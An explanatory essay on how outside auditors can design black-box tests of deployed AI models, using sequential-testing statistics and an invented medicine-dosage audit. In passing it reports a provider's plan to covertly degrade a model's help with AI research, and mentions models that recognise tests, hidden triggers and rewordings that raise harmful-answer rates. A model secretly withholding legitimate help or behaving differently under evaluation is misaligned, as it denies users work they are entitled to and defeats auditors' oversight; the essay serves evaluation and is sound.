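# What an auditor can learn about a deployed AI model by choosing its tests

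## What does an auditor choose, and what does it not control?

An AI audit is a systematic check of whether an AI system complies with a law, meets an industry standard or matches a claim its developer has made. Many audits concern models that the public already uses. The organisation that runs the model (the provider) keeps it on its own computers and lets customers reach it at a network address (the endpoint). An outside auditor, who may be a regulator, a public institute, a researcher or a customer, sends text to the endpoint and reads what comes back.

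Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this black-box access. The auditor can only choose the inputs and see the outputs. They compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with fuller access could also inspect every component. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the other things a provider might share reveal less about the model's behavior. The same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how it behaves.

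The European Commission has a legal right to request access to a general-purpose AI model, according to its *Article 92* page. It may request access through an API (the interface by which software sends queries to the model) or by other means, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Most auditors have no such power and open an account like anyone else.

Suppose a public institute in that position wants to check a popular chat assistant for one failure: telling someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. It has the money and staff for 1,000 queries, where a query is one input and its response. It has no special arrangement with the provider. The institute and all its results below are invented.

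### The institute's choices

The institute decides what to ask. It can send a bare question about the daily limit for paracetamol, or a long, rambling message from a parent whose child has had a fever since midnight. It also decides how to score the response. A test is a kind of query together with a scoring rule. Scoring takes judgment, such as deciding whether a response is dangerous if it gives the right dose for a healthy adult to someone who has just mentioned liver disease. The institute should write that decision down before it reads any responses.

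The auditor decides how many times to ask each question, in what order, on which days, from which account, and when to stop. The day matters if the provider replaces the model partway through the audit, and the account matters because providers do not treat all accounts alike.

Repetition matters because chance affects every answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, software draws one fragment, and the process repeats. Cen and Alur describe a model as a rule that assigns to each input a distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. A response is one draw from that distribution. Suppose the model answers a certain question with a dangerous dose 3% of the time. If the institute asks the question once, it has a 97% chance of missing the failure. Asking 20 times raises the chance of seeing the failure at least once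 to 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. But if the institute asks every question 20 times, it can ask only 50 different questions.

### What it cannot set or see

The institute does not control the draw itself or the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine how the model responds to a given input. The provider can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. The institute also does not control the model's effort, such as how much it reasons before it answers.

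An auditor also doesn't control the software around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers (automated checks that sort text as risky or not) on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a request that looks like risky hacking work may go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes similar re-routing for Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. On the API, switching is off unless the customer sets it up, and a blocked request comes back with a reason for stopping. Two auditors could therefore send the same biology question to Opus 5.5, and the one using the app could get a response from Opus 5 while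 the one using the API gets none.

In June 2026 Anthropic described a safeguard that users would not see, in the system card for Fable 5 (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the passage. When a user asked for help in developing frontier language models, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness rather than hand the request to another model. Its methods would include altering the prompt and adding "steering vectors", which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. After an outcry, which Willison (2026) records in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised.

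The critics had a document to object to, but an auditor with access only to the endpoint would have seen some mediocre answers about training language models. The auditor would have struggled to tell whether the model had been deliberately limited or was just not very good at the subject.

Even if the institute records the model name it typed into a request, it may not know which model answered. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells approved customers of its security models that the model behind an alias (a general name that stands in for a specific model) can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for them.

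### Controlled sensing

Engineers have a theory, called controlled sensing, for choosing measurements to infer a state that the choice doesn't affect. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) distinguishes it from ordinary control. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature in order to change it, whereas a doctor's choice between a blood test and a scan affects only what she will see, not the illness.

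Their set-up has a short list of hypotheses, each a claim about the model specific enough to assign a probability to every possible test result. For example, one hypothesis might be that the assistant gives a dangerous dose on 1% of these questions, and another that it does so on 5%. At each step the auditor picks a test and sees the result. The central assumption is that once the auditor has picked a test, the probability of each result depends only on that test and the true hypothesis, not on earlier tests or results.

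The probability of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of its individual answers. Suppose the institute sees two safe answers and then a dangerous one. Under the 1% hypothesis, that record has probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.010. Under the 5% hypothesis, it has probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. The record is about 4.6 times as likely under the 5% hypothesis, and this ratio would be the same if the dangerous answer had come first.

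Under this assumption, the auditor may still look at earlier answers before choosing the next test, but the system under test must not have a memory that affects its answers.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may request access "to inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. Unlike the institute, an auditor with that access has some control over the system as well as the ability to observe it.

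### When one query changes the next answer

Deployed assistants do have memories, several of them in fact, and they differ in how hard they are to get around.

Conversation history is the easiest of these to control. Within a chat, the model reads everything said so far, so its answer to question 7 can depend on the previous six questions and answers. The institute can avoid this by opening a new conversation for each question. *SLICE* (2026) presents a general statistical method for drawing conclusions while data are still coming in. When it applies the method to a provider that secretly swaps models, it makes each query a separate call with the same prompt and no history, and so treats the replies as independent draws from one distribution. This is sound for the paper's data, in which the replies were real and the switching between models was simulated. On a live service, treating replies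 this way requires assumptions about the provider as well as the model. If the institute needs long conversations, because some failures may appear only after ten turns, it can treat each conversation as a single observation, so that its 1,000 queries yield 100 observations.

Some assistants also carry notes from one conversation into another. Anthropic's classifiers review these notes along with files and search results, so text that the institute did not type in the current conversation can trigger a switch to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's help page, after a switch in one of its apps, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. A user who switches back may trigger the same check again while the message that set it off is still there.

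Account history is the most awkward of these, because starting a new conversation does not clear it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access. For a single user, it may first delay responses while it runs more checks. In June 2026 an OpenAI help page linked such checks to the request and to "recent activity on your account". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, from early 2026, describes rerouting high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2, with account-level checks. OpenAI planned to apply most of these checks to individual requests instead, which would suit auditors better.

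Questions about paracetamol will probably not trigger any of this, but an institute testing for help with hacking or pathogens is more likely to. If it spends its first 200 queries on its most alarming requests, the other 800 may go to a different model, or to no model. It would do better to leave the alarming requests until last, and to repeat some of its opening questions at the end, from the same account, to check whether the answers have changed by more than chance would explain.

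The theory can partly account for this. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) lets each result depend on the previous result as well as the current test, and still gives a testing procedure that is optimal in the long run. But the auditor must know, under every hypothesis, how each result changes the probabilities of the next, and every result must remain possible after every other. The auditor can't meet the first condition if the provider's systems build up a trust score over weeks by a rule that nobody outside knows. A blocked account violates the second, since every later query returns the same error.

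A provider that keeps logs can also read the institute's questions and fix the assistant on only those questions before the next round. The EU regulation addresses a similar risk by allowing the European Commission to require a provider to disable logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation require.

All of this tells against one claim that Cen and Alur make for black-box audits, that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor's queries get the treatment that everyone else's get. They do list protection against manipulation among the problems still to solve, but an audit can go wrong in this way without anyone manipulating anything. An ordinary abuse filter is enough. (A model that can itself tell a test from real use is a further complication.)

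### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who asks whether the assistant is safe with medicines may want to know if the failure ever happens, if it happens often, or if the assistant has changed since somebody checked it in the spring. The institute needs different tests for each of these questions.

Whether the assistant can give a dangerous answer is a question about its worst case. Cen and Alur express this kind of requirement as a limit on the highest harm score that any response receives over some set of inputs. One dangerous answer is enough to show that the assistant fails the requirement, but safe answers never quite prove that it passes, because the institute cannot ask everything and the same question may draw a different answer tomorrow. The institute should therefore search unfairly, asking leading, confusing and hostile questions and following up wherever the assistant falters.

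The share of queries that fail in an unfair search is not the rate at which the failure occurs in use. A failure rate is the share of queries, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the model misbehaves. The natural distribution here is the mix of medicine questions that users really ask. Suppose 2% of those questions concern small children. The institute suspects trouble there, so it asks 500 questions about small children and 500 about adults, and gets 50 dangerous answers for children and none for adults. The model has failed on 5% of the institute's queries. Since it failed on 50 of 500 questions about children, or 10%, its estimated failure rate among users' questions is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%.

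Now suppose the provider has promised a failure rate of at most 1%, and the institute draws all 1,000 queries at random from real use. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time will produce 10 failures on average, but sometimes 13 or 14 by chance. If the institute objects at 16 or more failures, it will wrongly accuse such an assistant a little under 5% of the time. A verdict of misbehaviour against a model that meets the requirement is called a false alarm. The same rule catches an assistant that fails 2% of the time in roughly 84% of audits and misses it in the rest. Raising the threshold to 20 would mean fewer false alarms but more misses. Under the original rule, the 50 failures in the lopsided sample of children and adults would have led the institute to object, even though the assistant, on those figures, was well within the promised rate.

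The rule also starts from the presumption that the provider is keeping its word until the count shows otherwise. Cen and Alur compare this to the burden of proof in law, using the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't state the presumption. If the tool is presumed fair, a significant result can only be a finding against it. An audit of a fair tool therefore can't be expected to produce one, and employers have an incentive to hand over as little data as they can. If the tool is presumed unfair, the employer has to supply the evidence that it is fair. In the institute's case, twelve failures in 1,000 would not raise an alarm, but they would not show that the provider had kept its promise either.

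Failure counts are least useful for telling whether the model is the same one as before. Say the institute finds 12 failures in March and 20 in June, using fresh random samples. Two runs on one unchanged model would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. Equal counts would not show that the model is unchanged, since two different models can fail equally often on different questions. Researchers have built separate tools for detecting a change of model, and *KBF* (2026) compares several. One of them, LLMmap, sends eight fixed queries and matches the answers against a library of known models. Another method asks for random output because, as *SLICE* explains, language models are bad at producing random numbers, each in its own reproducible way. If the institute uses 100 of its queries to ask for random numbers, it may learn whether the model has changed, but it will have 900 left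 for questions about medicines.

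## How much can a single chosen test reveal?

Suppose the provider of the medicine assistant says it is still running the large model it ran in the spring, but the institute suspects it has switched to a cheaper one. The institute knows from earlier work how both models do on two tests. Test A is a plain question about a maximum dose. The large model passes it 90% of the time and the cheaper model 80%. Test B is a long message that mentions a liver condition halfway through. The large model passes it 50% of the time and the cheaper model 20%.

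Test A is closer to what people usually ask, which would be an advantage if the institute were estimating a failure rate. But if the large model is running, each query of test B provides about six times as much evidence for telling the two models apart.

### Uncertainty before and after an answer

Before it sends anything, the institute thinks the two models equally likely. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

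H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 0.693 nats, and certainty has an entropy of zero.

Now the institute sends one B query. If the assistant passes, the probability that it is the large model rises to 71%, and the entropy falls to 0.598. If it fails, that probability drops to 38%, with an entropy of 0.666. The institute expects a pass 35% of the time (halfway between 50% and 20%), so its expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.35 × 0.598 + 0.65 × 0.666, or 0.642. The expected information gain is the prior uncertainty minus this expected uncertainty:

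gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

This comes to 0.051 nats for B and 0.010 for A. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with proposing to pick the test with the largest expected gain at each step.

The gain depends on what the auditor already believes. If the institute were 99% sure of the large model, a B query would have an expected gain of only 0.002 nats, because little uncertainty would be left to remove. To plan how many queries it needs, the institute wants a measure that depends only on the test and the two hypotheses.

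### Evidence per query

Suppose the large model is in fact running. Each pass on B multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. On a logarithmic scale a pass adds 0.916 and a failure takes away 0.470. The large model passes half the time, so the average is a gain of 0.223 nats per query. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In general, if a test gives answer y with probability P(y) under the true hypothesis and Q(y) under a rival,

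D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)]

For A, a pass adds 0.118 nats and a failure subtracts 0.693. The large model passes nine times in ten, so the average gain is 0.037 nats.

Evidence of 100 to 1 is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Dividing this by the divergence per query gives about 125 queries with A and 21 with B. The divergence is not symmetric, so these counts change if the cheap model is running instead. Each query then yields 0.044 nats with A and 0.193 with B, and reaching 100 to 1 against the large model takes about 104 queries with A or 24 with B.

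These are averages, and a single audit can differ widely from them. In nearly one audit in five, the large model will pass eight or fewer of its 21 B queries. The odds are then at most 3.4 to 1, and the institute would have to keep testing.

The gap between two pass rates is a poor guide to the divergence. A test that one model passes 55% of the time and the other 45% yields 0.020 nats if the first is true. With the same ten-point gap at 99% and 89%, the yield is 0.081. A result that one model almost never produces is strong evidence when it turns up, and if the rival could never produce it at all, one sighting would settle the matter. (The theorems below exclude that case.)

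An auditor who mixes tests can add up the evidence from each. The expected total is the sum, over the tests, of each test's expected number of uses times its divergence (Balsubramani, 2026, *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*). Sixty A queries and eleven B queries therefore give about 4.7 nats, or just over 100 to 1. The rule holds even if the auditor chose each test based on earlier answers.

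### Sending the same prompt again

All of this relies on controlled sensing's assumption of independent answers, and resending a single prompt can break it badly.

Many services let the customer set a "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each fragment of text is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely fragment, so an idealised model gives the same response to the same prompt every time. Suppose the institute sends one B message to such a model 21 times and gets 21 passes. The evidence favours the large model by only 2.5 to 1, because after the first pass the other 20 were certain under both hypotheses. If the institute multiplied the odds by 2.5 for every pass, it would wrongly get a figure of more than 200 million to 1.

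Chernoff makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where repeating a test is useless except to correct for measurement error. The institute solves this by writing a large pool of B messages and drawing a new one at random each time. The 50% and 20% are then pass rates over the pool, and the random draw makes each result a matter of chance even if the model is deterministic. Trivial rewordings of one message would not work, because a model that fails one will probably fail the rest.

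Where the theory recommends repeating a test, an auditor should therefore read it as sending another query of the same kind.

### When the number of queries is fixed in advance

An auditor with a budget of, say, 100 queries may decide to spend them all and then name the likelier model. It can go wrong in two ways, by naming the cheap model when the large one is running or the reverse, and it cares about both. The measure that suits this case is the Chernoff information:

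C(P, Q) = max over s between 0 and 1 of −ln Σ P(y)^s Q(y)^(1−s)

The number s sets the weight on each hypothesis, and maximizing over s gives the tightest limit on the errors. After n independent queries, the two error probabilities add up to at most e^(−nC), where C is 0.0101 for test A and 0.0528 for test B. To guarantee a total of no more than 1%, the institute needs 455 queries of A or 88 of B. This limit is conservative, so fewer queries will usually be enough.

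Nitinawarat and colleagues ask whether an auditor with a fixed number of queries gains anything by choosing each test based on earlier answers. With two hypotheses, the auditor gains nothing in the long run. As the number of queries grows, the lowest attainable error shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the largest Chernoff information of any available test. The auditor can reach that rate by repeating the test with the most Chernoff information, so the institute can choose B at the start and use it for every query.

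With three hypotheses this is no longer true. The paper's example has three sensors watching three places, with an event at exactly one of them. The sensor at the event reads 1 with a small probability, say 10%, and the other two read 1 with probability 90%. The observer can read one sensor at a time. The third sensor can't help distinguish an event at the first place from one at the second, because it reads 1 with probability 90% in both cases. The best plan made in advance divides the readings equally among the sensors, so for any given pair of places, a third of the readings are wasted.

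An adaptive observer reads the sensor at whichever place currently looks most likely, which tests that place against the other two at once. With these numbers, the error shrinks at a rate of 0.341 per reading under the best fixed plan and at least 0.445 under the adaptive one, so the adaptive observer needs nearly a quarter fewer readings to reach the same very small error. An institute that knows the provider has botched an update to one of three topics, but not which one, faces much the same problem. Nitinawarat and colleagues could not find the best adaptive plan in general, and they describe the problem as hard even with three hypotheses.

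### Chernoff's procedure

If the auditor may also decide when to stop, it can use a procedure that Herman Chernoff published in 1959. It works as follows.

1. After each answer, work out how probable the whole record is under each hypothesis, and take the likeliest hypothesis as if it were true.
2. For each mix of tests, find the rival that the mix separates least well from this leader, measured by average KL divergence. Choose the mix for which that worst figure is highest.
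3. Draw the next test at random from the mix, send it, and return to the first step.
4. Stop when the leader is a set number of times as likely as its nearest rival, and declare the leader true.

The mix in the second step matters when no single test separates the leader from every rival. Suppose one test separates the leader only from its first rival, at 0.2 nats per query, and another separates it only from its second rival, at 0.1 nats per query. The procedure uses the first test for a third of its queries and the second test for the rest, so evidence against each rival grows at 0.067 nats per query. Reaching evidence of 100 to 1 against each rival then takes about 69 queries.

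In Chernoff's theory, the stopping threshold depends on the cost of a query relative to the loss from a wrong verdict. He proved that the procedure is optimal in the limit as the cost of a query approaches zero. Any procedure that does better under one hypothesis must do far worse under another.

The result for two hypotheses changes when the auditor can choose when to stop. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) shows that adapting then helps whenever the best test for confirming one hypothesis is not the best for confirming the other. Suppose a new test, C, produces a certain mistake 10% of the time with the cheap model and 0.1% of the time with the large model, and another, D, produces a different mistake with those rates reversed. While the large model seems more likely, D is the better test, since it yields 0.367 nats against 0.100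 for C. An auditor who switches tests whenever the more likely model changes needs about 13 queries on average to reach odds of 100 to 1, whereas a fixed half-and-half mix needs about 20. In a numerical example from the paper, with noisy readings, adapting saves about 24%. Adapting saves nothing with the original tests, because B is better than A whichever model is running.

*A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) gives evidence on how soon these long-run results take hold. It compares Chernoff's procedure with a rule by Box and Hill, which picks the test with the largest approximate information gain. The task was to find the one simulated coin that landed heads at a different rate from the others, with both rates known. Each run stopped when one answer was 99 times as likely as the next most likely.

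In one version with three coins, the theory predicted that the Box–Hill rule would need about a quarter more tosses than Chernoff's. But over 100 runs of each, the Box–Hill rule needed 140 tosses on average, and Chernoff's needed 201. Changing Chernoff's rule slightly, so that it tossed the coin that was currently the most likely rival to the leader, reduced the average to 115. Chernoff later accepted the criticism. His procedure relies as heavily on a leader that emerges from a handful of observations as on one that emerges from hundreds, so it can waste its early queries on a test that suits the wrong hypothesis. He also notes that Lindley's rule is optimal in the long run only in special symmetric problems. For an auditor with 1,000 queries and many candidates, I expect the early stage to matter more, if only because it uses so many of the queries.

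Choosing tests still saved many tosses in the same simulations. Meeter and colleagues compared Chernoff's procedure with tossing coins at random when one coin landed heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. With three coins, Chernoff's procedure took 1,518 tosses on average and random tossing took 2,695. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206. The simple formula, which divides the required evidence by the divergence, gives about 920 tosses for any number of coins because it counts only the tosses needed to confirm the odd coin. With twelve coins, most of the tosses went on finding it. The institute's figure of 21 queries is likewise for two candidates and would be higher with more.

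The formula also fails when the hypotheses share a boundary. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, at odds of 100 to 1, takes about 190 queries if the lower rate is true, and telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 97,000. If the question is whether the rate is above or below 1%, the divergence from the nearest rival shrinks to zero as the true rate approaches 1%. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended Chernoff's result to infinitely many hypotheses, but as Chernoff explains, the optimality fails at such a boundary. Later work avoided this problem with an indifference zone, a range of values in which either verdict is acceptable. For example, the institute could decide that it must clear an assistant that fails 1% of the time, must catch one that fails 2% of the time, and will accept either verdict in between.

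### Hypotheses that predict the same answers

Suppose the provider has trained the cheap model further on dosage questions, and it now passes A 90% of the time and B 50% of the time, just like the large one. Both divergences are then zero. Every answer multiplies the odds by one, so the institute's odds are the same after 1,000 queries as they were at the start.

Statisticians call two hypotheses identifiable if at least one available test would give different results under them. Naghshvar and Javidi's first assumption is that every pair of hypotheses is identifiable, meaning that some test has a divergence above zero for that pair. Different pairs can rely on different tests, as they do in the three-sensor example, where no single test separates every pair. Chernoff's original proof required every test to separate every pair. Nitinawarat and colleagues removed this requirement by having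 the auditor occasionally pick a test at random, whichever hypothesis is in the lead.

Identifiability depends on the tests the auditor can send. The retrained cheap model might be distinguishable only on questions about tax law, so the institute would have to ask some to detect it. Before running any tests, an auditor can write down what each hypothesis predicts for each one and look for pairs of hypotheses whose predictions always match. To tell such a pair apart, it needs a new test or a different kind of access.

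Black-box access limits what new tests can reveal. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) defines a model in this setting only by its distribution of responses to each possible query, so two models with different weights but the same distributions count as one. In practice, the harder case is two models that differ only on a few queries the auditor will never think to send, as when one has a hidden trigger.

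### When one test can replace another

Sometimes an auditor can rank two tests without knowing which hypotheses it will need to tell apart. Suppose the institute can have B messages scored by a careful pharmacist or by a cheaper scorer whose verdicts are the same except that one in ten is reversed at random. Anyone with the pharmacist's verdicts could simulate the cheaper scorer's by reversing a random tenth of them, so the cheaper scorer's verdicts can't contain any information that the pharmacist's lack.

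This is the idea behind the statistician David Blackwell's ordering of experiments. One test ranks above another if an auditor could simulate the second test's results from the first's by adding noise that doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true. The higher-ranked test then has at least as large a divergence for every pair of hypotheses. The unreliable scorer lowers B's yield from 0.223 nats to 0.131 and raises the number of queries from 21 to 35. Naghshvar and Javidi show that if one test ranks above all the others, adapting has no long-run benefit, since the auditor can keep using that test.

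Most pairs of tests can't be ranked this way, including A and B. B yields far more information on average, but a failure on A favours the cheap model by 2 to 1, compared with only 1.6 to 1 for a failure on B, so adding noise to B's results could not turn them into A's. An auditor with one query left might reasonably choose A, depending on its prior beliefs and the consequences of a mistake.

### Finding informative queries for real models

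The institute knew both models' pass rates in advance. An auditor usually doesn't have these figures, and may have only a vague idea of which questions would reveal a difference. Helm and colleagues try to find those questions from data. They assume the auditor wants to classify a new model and has a collection of others whose relevant property it already knows, such as whether each was trained on sensitive material.

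Their method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. For any query, the auditor can then measure how far apart two models' responses are. Helm and colleagues write the squared distance between models f and f′ on query q as a sum:

d²(q; f, f′) = Σ αₖ(q) φₖ(f, f′)

This is called the discriminative factorization. Each k stands for one direction in which the models can differ. The term φₖ measures how much these two models differ in that direction, and αₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query reveals that difference. For example, a query about the boiling point of water may have an αₖ near zero in the direction that separates a biased assistant from a neutral one.

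A set of queries fails if every query in it has zero weight in some direction that matters. If a share ρ of the pool has zero weight in a direction, the chance that m random queries all miss it is ρ^m. The probability that the auditor can do no better than guess is at most the sum of these chances over all the directions, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. With r directions, ln(δ/(2r))/ln ρ queries, rounded up, are enough to keep this total below δ, provided that there are enough labelled models. For one direction and a δ of 5%, the auditor needs 10 queries if 69% of the pool has zero weight in that direction, and 36 if 90% does. This guarantees only that the auditor can beat a coin toss. If the embedding keeps every distinction between responses, the auditor can come close to the best accuracy that any classifier could reach.

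Helm and colleagues tried this on three auditing tasks, with the temperature at zero throughout.

In the first, they fine-tuned 100 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. For half of the copies, between 10% and 100% of the training examples were about politics and government. The auditor had to identify these copies. The informative queries were political questions, and the uninformative ones were trivia on unrelated subjects.

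The second task concerned hidden instructions. Each of 100 assistants had its own system prompt, and half of the prompts included a one-sentence instruction to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. Requests for recommendations could reveal this instruction, but questions such as the square root of 144 were unlikely to.

For the third, they built 120 chatbots for an invented company. All of them could search the company's public documents, and half could also reach restricted files on finance, staff, or both. The informative queries were about finance and staff, and the others were general questions about the company.

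The table shows the percentage of unseen models that a standard classifier labelled correctly when it used only informative queries. Guessing would score 50%. The figures for hidden instructions come from repeating that task on another model, Ministral 8B.

| What the auditor had to detect | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political material in fine-tuning | 70% | 80% | 88% |
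| Hidden bias in the system prompt | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Access to restricted documents | 83% | 99% | 100% |

One well-chosen question about finance or staff can often expose a chatbot that has files it shouldn't have, because the chatbot may answer from them. A mild preference for natural remedies shows up only as a tendency across many answers. In all three tasks, queries from the uninformative pool led to more errors but still did better than guessing. Fine-tuning a model on politics apparently leaves some trace even in its answers to trivia.

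Helm and colleagues then chose queries without considering what the queries were about. They tabulated the distance between every pair of models on every query, used a standard matrix method to extract the main pattern of variation, and kept the queries that contributed heavily to it. The chosen queries produced fewer errors than random ones, and the rejected queries produced more. Queries that the researchers had designed to be informative produced the fewest errors. The automatic split matched the researchers' own on only about 70% of the queries, compared with 50% by chance. On the hidden-instruction task, agreement fell to chance when they used a different embedding.

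The selection step doesn't use the labels, so it favours queries on which the models differ most, whatever the reason. These tasks may have hidden that weakness. If the chatbots had also varied a great deal in tone or length, the step might have picked queries that brought out those differences. The number of labelled models is another limit. In simulations with ten directions and 100 labelled models, extra queries barely helped, because the classifier had been trained on too few of the 1,024 possible combinations of traits.

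The researchers built all 320 systems and knew the correct label for each. The institute has only one endpoint, so to use the method it would have to build or borrow dozens of similar assistants, some with the suspected fault and some without, and hope that the fault looks the same in the provider's model as it does in those assistants.

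## What does a clean set of results say about rare failures?

Suppose the institute randomly samples 1,000 of the medicine questions users ask, and the assistant gives no dangerous doses. The institute can work out how high the failure rate could be before a clean result like this became surprising, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

### The zero-failure bound

If the assistant fails on a share p of queries, the chance that m independent queries all go well is

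(1 − p)^m

An auditor who wants at most a chance h of missing the failure needs this to be no more than h. For small p, −ln(1 − p) is close to p, so the number of queries required is about

m = ln(1/h) / p

If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing a failure, ln(1/h) is about 3, so catching one takes about 300 queries when the failure rate is 1% and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the exact figure for 1% as 299 and credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

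Solving the formula for the failure rate gives an upper limit of about 3/m after m clean queries. For the institute, this limit is 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that an assistant that fails more often than 0.3% would show at least one failure in at least 95% of such audits. It isn't the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what the institute believed before the audit.

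The result is enough to check the provider's promise of a failure rate of at most 1%. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would answer 1,000 queries without a failure only about 4 times in 100,000. But if the assistant has 10 million medicine conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the institute would need 30 million clean answers, equal to three days of the assistant's medicine conversations.

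Kaur also calculates how much a result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 queries.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 154 to 1 for the lower | 77 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.6 to 1 for the lower | 1.2 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.05 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |

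In the top row, even one failure is reassuring, because a rate of 1% would have produced about ten. In the bottom row, a clean result provides almost no evidence. A larger test has the same problem at lower rates. With 100,000 queries, a clean result shifts these odds by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for failures rarer than this, people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

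### Failures the scorer misses

So far the scorer has caught every dangerous answer. If it catches only a share s of them, the institute's clean result limits the rate of *detected* failures to 0.3%, and the limit on real failures is

3 / (m × s)

If the scorer misses half of all failures, the limit therefore doubles to 0.6%, or 60,000 dangerous answers a day. The institute would need 2,000 clean queries to bring it back to 0.3%.

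The auditor can estimate s by giving the scorer dangerous answers that a pharmacist has already identified. If the scorer catches 20 out of 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such answers, by the same formula that gave the zero-failure bound. This assumes that the 20 resemble the assistant's real mistakes. A scorer that looks for overdoses in milligrams might catch all 20 and still miss every overdose given in teaspoons, so a clean result would not be evidence that the assistant's teaspoon doses are safe.

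False alarms are easier to handle at this scale because a pharmacist can read the few flagged answers. They become a serious problem when an auditor collects thousands of responses to each question.

### Which questions the limit covers

The 0.3% limit applies to the mix of questions the institute sampled. If 2% of those questions concerned small children, only 20 of the 1,000 did, and 20 clean answers give an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate for questions about children. An assistant that gives a dangerous answer to one in ten questions about children, and to no others, would get through the audit without a failure 13.5% of the time. If questions about children became more common during a winter flu outbreak, its overall failure rate would rise even though the model had not changed.

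Repeating questions also shrinks the effective sample. If the institute asks 50 questions 20 times each and the repeats add nothing new, the limit is 5.8%. An auditor also learns little from a random sample about failures that need a hidden condition to set them off. Drawing queries from real conversations helps match the mix the model receives in use, but only for the period and users those conversations came from.

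### What hard questions can show

An institute that tests a model with misleading and hostile messages may find within an hour that it sometimes recommends a dangerous dose. If the same failure occurred in 0.01% of messages, a random sample of 1,000 would probably miss it, since the chance of seeing it even once is under 10%.

But the share of hostile messages that succeed depends on how good the institute is at writing them, and the institute has no good way to convert that share into a failure rate for ordinary use. It could correct its earlier, lopsided sample because it knew how common questions about children are. In this method, called importance sampling, the auditor samples heavily where failures are likely, then weights each result by how common that query is in real use compared with the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*,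 use it because ordinary sampling takes too many samples to find a rare output. But nobody knows the right weight for a message that took an afternoon of trial and error to write, because users might send something like it every day or never.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking at the wrong kinds of prompt.

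Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such jumps, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses to each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst rewordings.

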